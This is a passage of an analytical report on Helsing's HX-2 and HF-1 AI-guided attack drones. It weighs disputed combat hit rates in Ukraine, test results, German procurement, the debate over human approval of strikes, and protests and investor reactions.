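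### Is restraint a weakness?

Others in European defence share much of Scherf's view that restraint without the ability to act is weakness. In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview, Professor Wolfgang Koch argued that anyone who gives up superior technology also gives up the ability to act responsibly. Rieks said that if he banned AI while his opponents used it, he would have fully met his responsibility but would lose every conflict.

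This is a good argument for having accurate weapons, but a weak one for removing the confirmation step. Europe can still use an HX-2 that waits for approval. Requiring approval is a military disadvantage mainly when jamming cuts the link before the operator can approve, so that the drone turns back and the tank survives. If this happens often, Scherf's argument becomes much stronger. Rieks also argued that, even without any ethical concerns, it makes no operational sense to send something the commander can't influence into a changing battle.

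Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

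## How did soldiers, buyers and critics respond?

Ukrainian soldiers criticised the price of Helsing's drones before they criticised how the HX-2 flew. In an April 2025 Bloomberg investigation, a Ukrainian officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, said an HF-1 cost €16,700, which he thought was far too much for a plywood drone when a similar one cost no more than €2,200. According to Militarnyi's summary of the investigation, Helsing's Ukrainian partner, Terminal Autonomy, had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If both prices are right, Helsing's contribution accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total. Soldiers also complained that the software worked less well than software on much cheaper drones.

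Brünjes wouldn't tell Bloomberg the HF-1's price, but he said it was lower than Karpiuk claimed and that the criticism was unfounded. He said the pricing met the standards of the German and Ukrainian defence ministries, and that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost. That is a best case, so we can't infer much about the average flight from it. Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, said Altra still had problems but was working really well, with weekly updates and hits at up to 75 km.

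DW later interviewed a senior sergeant named Oleksandr Karpyuk, possibly the same man. He said the HF-1 had started badly but improved after soldiers' feedback, and had hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk. Cost per hit is a better comparison than cost per drone. At a 50% hit rate, a €16,700 drone costs about €33,000 per hit. A €2,200 drone would cost the same per hit if one in 15 hit its target. But the HF-1 would need far fewer launches, which matters because crews are in danger whenever they set up a drone.

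Bloomberg also criticised Helsing for announcing contracts too early. Two months after the company publicised the order for 6,000 HX-2s, Germany's defence ministry had not committed to paying for them, and would do so only once Helsing had met basic conditions.

### The dispute of January 2026

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders for Helsing's drones. Bloomberg had seen an internal German presentation, dated 20 November 2025, from a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department at the defence ministry. According to the presentation, as reported in Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026), only 25% of HX-2s launched successfully when Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit, tested them at the front. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with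 the launch catapult.

The number of drones in that trial does not appear to be public. The 25% could therefore mean one launch out of four or 25 out of 100, and it would be much weaker evidence if there were only four launches.

The presentation also listed three AI functions the drones should have had: guidance to the target area, recognition of the target in the camera image, and guidance in the final approach. Espreso reports that some of these were missing, while Kyiv Post reports that the drones lacked all the necessary components. If either report is right, the trial didn't test Helsing's complete software, and Helsing supplied drones without some of the features meant to justify their price.

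Bloomberg's sources said jamming near the front cut the drones off from their operators. Espreso attributes this to all five sources, but Kutielieva and Balachuk attribute it to three. Losing the link is much worse for a drone without AI guidance, because it has little else to guide it.

Demand for the older drone seemed weak too. Around 40% of the HF-1s Helsing had delivered were still in Ukraine's stockpiles, and the parties were converting the rest of the contract to HX-2s. Helsing replied that the contract had always provided for this switch. According to the presentation and two sources, Germany would not pay for another order until Ukraine showed renewed interest.

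Helsing told Bloomberg that it didn't know of the presentation, and it denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front. In a public statement the same day, Helsing (2026) wrote that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. Helsing also said that the drone was approved for frontline use and listed in the Ukrainian army's central ordering system, and that the company was delivering several hundred a month.

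A spokeswoman for the German defence ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. She added that such trials are meant to let companies test their systems under various conditions. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on classified information. Helsing then dismissed Bloomberg's main source as "unapproved and unverified", according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*.

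The document's lack of ministerial approval is a reason for caution, but its test results could still be accurate. Helsing could have settled much of the argument by publishing the number of attempted and successful launches. Its statement gave neither figure and did not mention the missing AI functions.

The two accounts of demand are easier to reconcile. The Defense Post wrote that the Ukrainian army had ordered more than 1,000 HX-2s, but Helsing said only that the unit had requested them. Ukrainian units can want a drone while the governments that buy it hold back. The request still counts in Helsing's favour, because a unit would be unlikely to ask for 1,000 more drones if it expected most of them to fail to launch. However, the unit had little to lose by asking, since Germany was paying.

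### Hits and misses in combat

Later in January, journalists obtained figures on hits as well as launches. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Welt, cites a Ukrainian document submitted to the German defence ministry. According to the document, the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases (36%).

The sources disagree about why the others failed. POLITICO's report, republished as ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), mostly blames technical faults, including unstable video, rather than Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming for the low rate, but it also describes a fixed camera without zoom. Operators lost drones because they had to fly dangerously close to identify a target. The camera affects human control as well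 as accuracy, because an operator needs a clear view of a target to confirm it properly.

Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. Fourteen flights are indeed too few to establish an exact hit rate. If the flights were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 60%. But it isn't compatible with the rates Helsing reports from tests. A drone that hits 90% of the time would do this badly in 14 flights only about once in a million tries. The conditions at the front, or the drones themselves, must have been very different from those in the tests.

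Company representatives and defence officials said the figures came from an earlier configuration, which may explain part of the gap. Helsing's answer to POLITICO also implies that nearly all the HX-2s it had delivered were still unused, if it was sending Ukraine several hundred a month and at most a few dozen had flown at the front.

Welt also spoke to a Ukrainian soldier called Jura, whose account Pflueger (2026) quotes in an article for IMI. In his unit, about 40% of missions ended in a hit or near miss. Almost one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or a technical defect. Helsing employees then went to the front with the unit and spent several nights preparing, but several more drones crashed straight after leaving the catapult. Jura said the developers later called the experience something like a "cold shower".

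That account is bad for Helsing, but it's hard to reconcile with a drone that takes off only a quarter of the time. The 14th Regiment's trial may have involved a faulty batch or catapult. It's also unclear from the reports whether the 14 cases in the Ukrainian document include failed launches, so multiplying the two percentages would be a mistake.

### Near-perfect tests

Helsing says the HX-2 hit all or very nearly all of its targets in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The Trumpet's *Germany Wants 12,000 Kamikaze Drones* relays reports in Bild and the Financial Times that, in a secret German test in October 2025, Helsing hit its targets 17 times, while its Berlin competitor Stark failed in both attempts. Pflueger points out that Bild's former editor-in-chief, Johannes Boie, had become Helsing's head of marketing and communications that August. This is a reason to read Bild's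 coverage of Helsing with care, though the Financial Times has no such connection.

In December 2025 Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, said both companies' drones had achieved a hit probability of over 90% in recent tests, according to UNITED24 Media. He considered this good enough to start buying them.

American soldiers tried the HX-2 in Lithuania in spring 2026. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, cites an Axios report of 15 hits and two near misses from 17 drones. Helsing and many other companies had large numbers of engineers there. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him they were also using the drone for reconnaissance, because it could find and track targets and fly despite jamming.

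Helsing reported another "100% strike rate" from three weeks of testing with the Portuguese army that autumn, some of it against moving targets. This time the tests included jamming, but Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, mentions only jamming of satellite navigation, which the HX-2 doesn't need. Bloomberg's sources had complained about jamming of the link to the operator.

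These results are good evidence that a working HX-2 can find and hit a target. They are weaker evidence of how it performs in war, where crews face enemy fire and can't always wait for good weather or have the manufacturer's engineers beside them.

### Back at the front

A DW reporter joined a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The crew had chosen the day based on the wind, rain and cloud. The motor failed to start at first and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, but it took off on the second attempt. Then the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew called off the mission.

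On the next mission, the crew hit a truck, which they credited to better weather. DW's reporter had left by then, but the soldiers had video of the strike from a reconnaissance drone. Two missions are too few to establish a hit rate. The report is still valuable because a journalist saw the failure first-hand, and because soldiers who knew the drone's faults still wanted to use it. Karpyuk said he would keep working with the HX-2 and that the Russians had nothing comparable.

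Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade reported much better results in a video by the state-owned UNITED24 Media, saying that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. They blamed the rest on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss, the same two weaknesses Bloomberg's sources had described. They also praised Helsing's round-the-clock support and asked for a larger warhead. A state broadcaster in a country at war has reasons to show a donated weapon at its best, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

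Helsing has described the HX-2's combat record differently to different audiences. It told DW that too few of the drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it didn't answer when DW asked in late April about the current hit rate. In July, when it announced its American factory, it called the HX-2 "combat-proven" and said thousands had been successfully deployed to the front lines, according to sUAS News. A few more months of flying may explain some of the difference, and "deployed" may mean only that the drones had reached the front. But if thousands had flown in combat, Helsing should have had enough data to publish a hit rate.

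In October 2026 a defence industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian units had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the previous year, and that demand was growing in areas where Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, didn't work. The HX-2 uses its own radio link, so crews could reach targets near Donetsk that other drones couldn't. This is a plausible reason for demand to recover. However, the source spoke of "our end-users", which suggests a commercial interest in the drone. The source also gave no figures for orders or hits.

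24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* ("Starlink alternative or marketing ploy", 2026), a Ukrainian report, wrongly attributes these claims to Ukraine's defence ministry. It does include a caution from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that independent confirmation is hard to find. The report also casts doubt on whether Helsing can supply enough drones. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in the summer of 2026, or over 3,300 a month, while Helsing planned to reach 2,500 a month with a second factory.

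### What Germany bought and tested

Germany's defence ministry knew about the poor results in Ukraine when it prepared to buy the HX-2 for its own army, and two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking those results into account. It planned to spend €267.7 million on 4,350 drones, simulators, training equipment and accessories, with an option to buy up to 20,000 more drones. That works out at about €61,500 per drone, roughly twice the price The Economist had reported. Helsing said its price also covered warheads, software, ground control equipment and support, and called it one of the most competitive on the market.

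The Bundestag's budget committee approved the first orders from Helsing and Stark in February 2026, but for less than the ministry had hoped, according to The Trumpet's *Germany Buys Combat Drones*. The contracts included strict performance targets, Defence24 reported. The compromise was sensible because the army could start training and testing before it committed to buying the drone in large numbers.

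In November the German procurement office announced that the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus had both passed live-fire trials. Höller places the trials in the week of 9 November, but hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that only the HX-2 finished then and that the Virtus finished in late August. The office released photographs of each drone just before it struck a tank, but did not say how many drones it had fired or how many had hit.

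The trials covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the effect of the warhead. They gave Germany official confirmation that the HX-2's warhead works, which the earlier hit rates couldn't provide. But many of the failures in Ukraine happened earlier in the attack, on the catapult or when the link broke, and the trials weren't designed to test those stages.

### Protests against the company and the weapon

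The best-known protests were about Daniel Ek's investments in Helsing. Some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify after the first one in 2021. After his investment company led a €600 million round in June 2025, Deerhoof announced that it was taking its music off Spotify because it didn't want its success tied to military AI. King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack announced their departures later that year.

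Helsing was a software company during the first protest and had begun making drones by the second, so the musicians' fears had become more concrete. But the musicians objected to earning money for an investor in military AI, whatever Helsing made. A boycott of Spotify puts little direct pressure on Helsing, because its customers are governments.

Pflueger criticises both the HX-2 and Germany's decision to buy attack drones at all. He complains that the public argued about whether the drones worked but hardly discussed whether the army should have them. In 2020 and 2021, German politicians had debated ethical criteria for using armed drones at length, though he thinks the debate partly served to legitimise such weapons. He found no such criteria in the plans for the HX-2 and the Virtus. He also objects to their makers using the war in Ukraine as a testing ground.

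Pflueger's complaint about the debate is fair, because if Helsing fixed every catapult and camera, it would answer nearly all of the criticism in the press but none of his. His objection to testing in Ukraine is less persuasive, because Ukraine is defending itself and its soldiers told DW that they wanted to keep using the drone.

The Spectator (2026) criticised the purchase on different grounds, asking how Europe could call it defence sovereignty when the two companies' largest investors were in Silicon Valley. That description fits Stark, which is backed by the American investor Peter Thiel, better than it fits Helsing. American firms such as General Catalyst own part of Helsing, but a Swede led its 2025 funding round and is its chairman.

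### What investors thought

The funding round that angered musicians valued Helsing at €12 billion, or about $14 billion, more than twice its valuation before it unveiled the HX-2. A later company profile, *Helsing: Deep Dive*, put the valuation at close to $18 billion, but described a high risk that the company would fail to deliver on so many projects.

Bad reports from the front evidently did not deter investors. But Helsing's valuation isn't good evidence about the HX-2, because the company also makes combat aircraft and military software, and investors were buying in when European governments were spending far more on defence. Reil said in October 2025 that the defence tech industry was in a bubble, according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). He expected some investors to lose money and about 80% of Europe's defence start-ups to fail.
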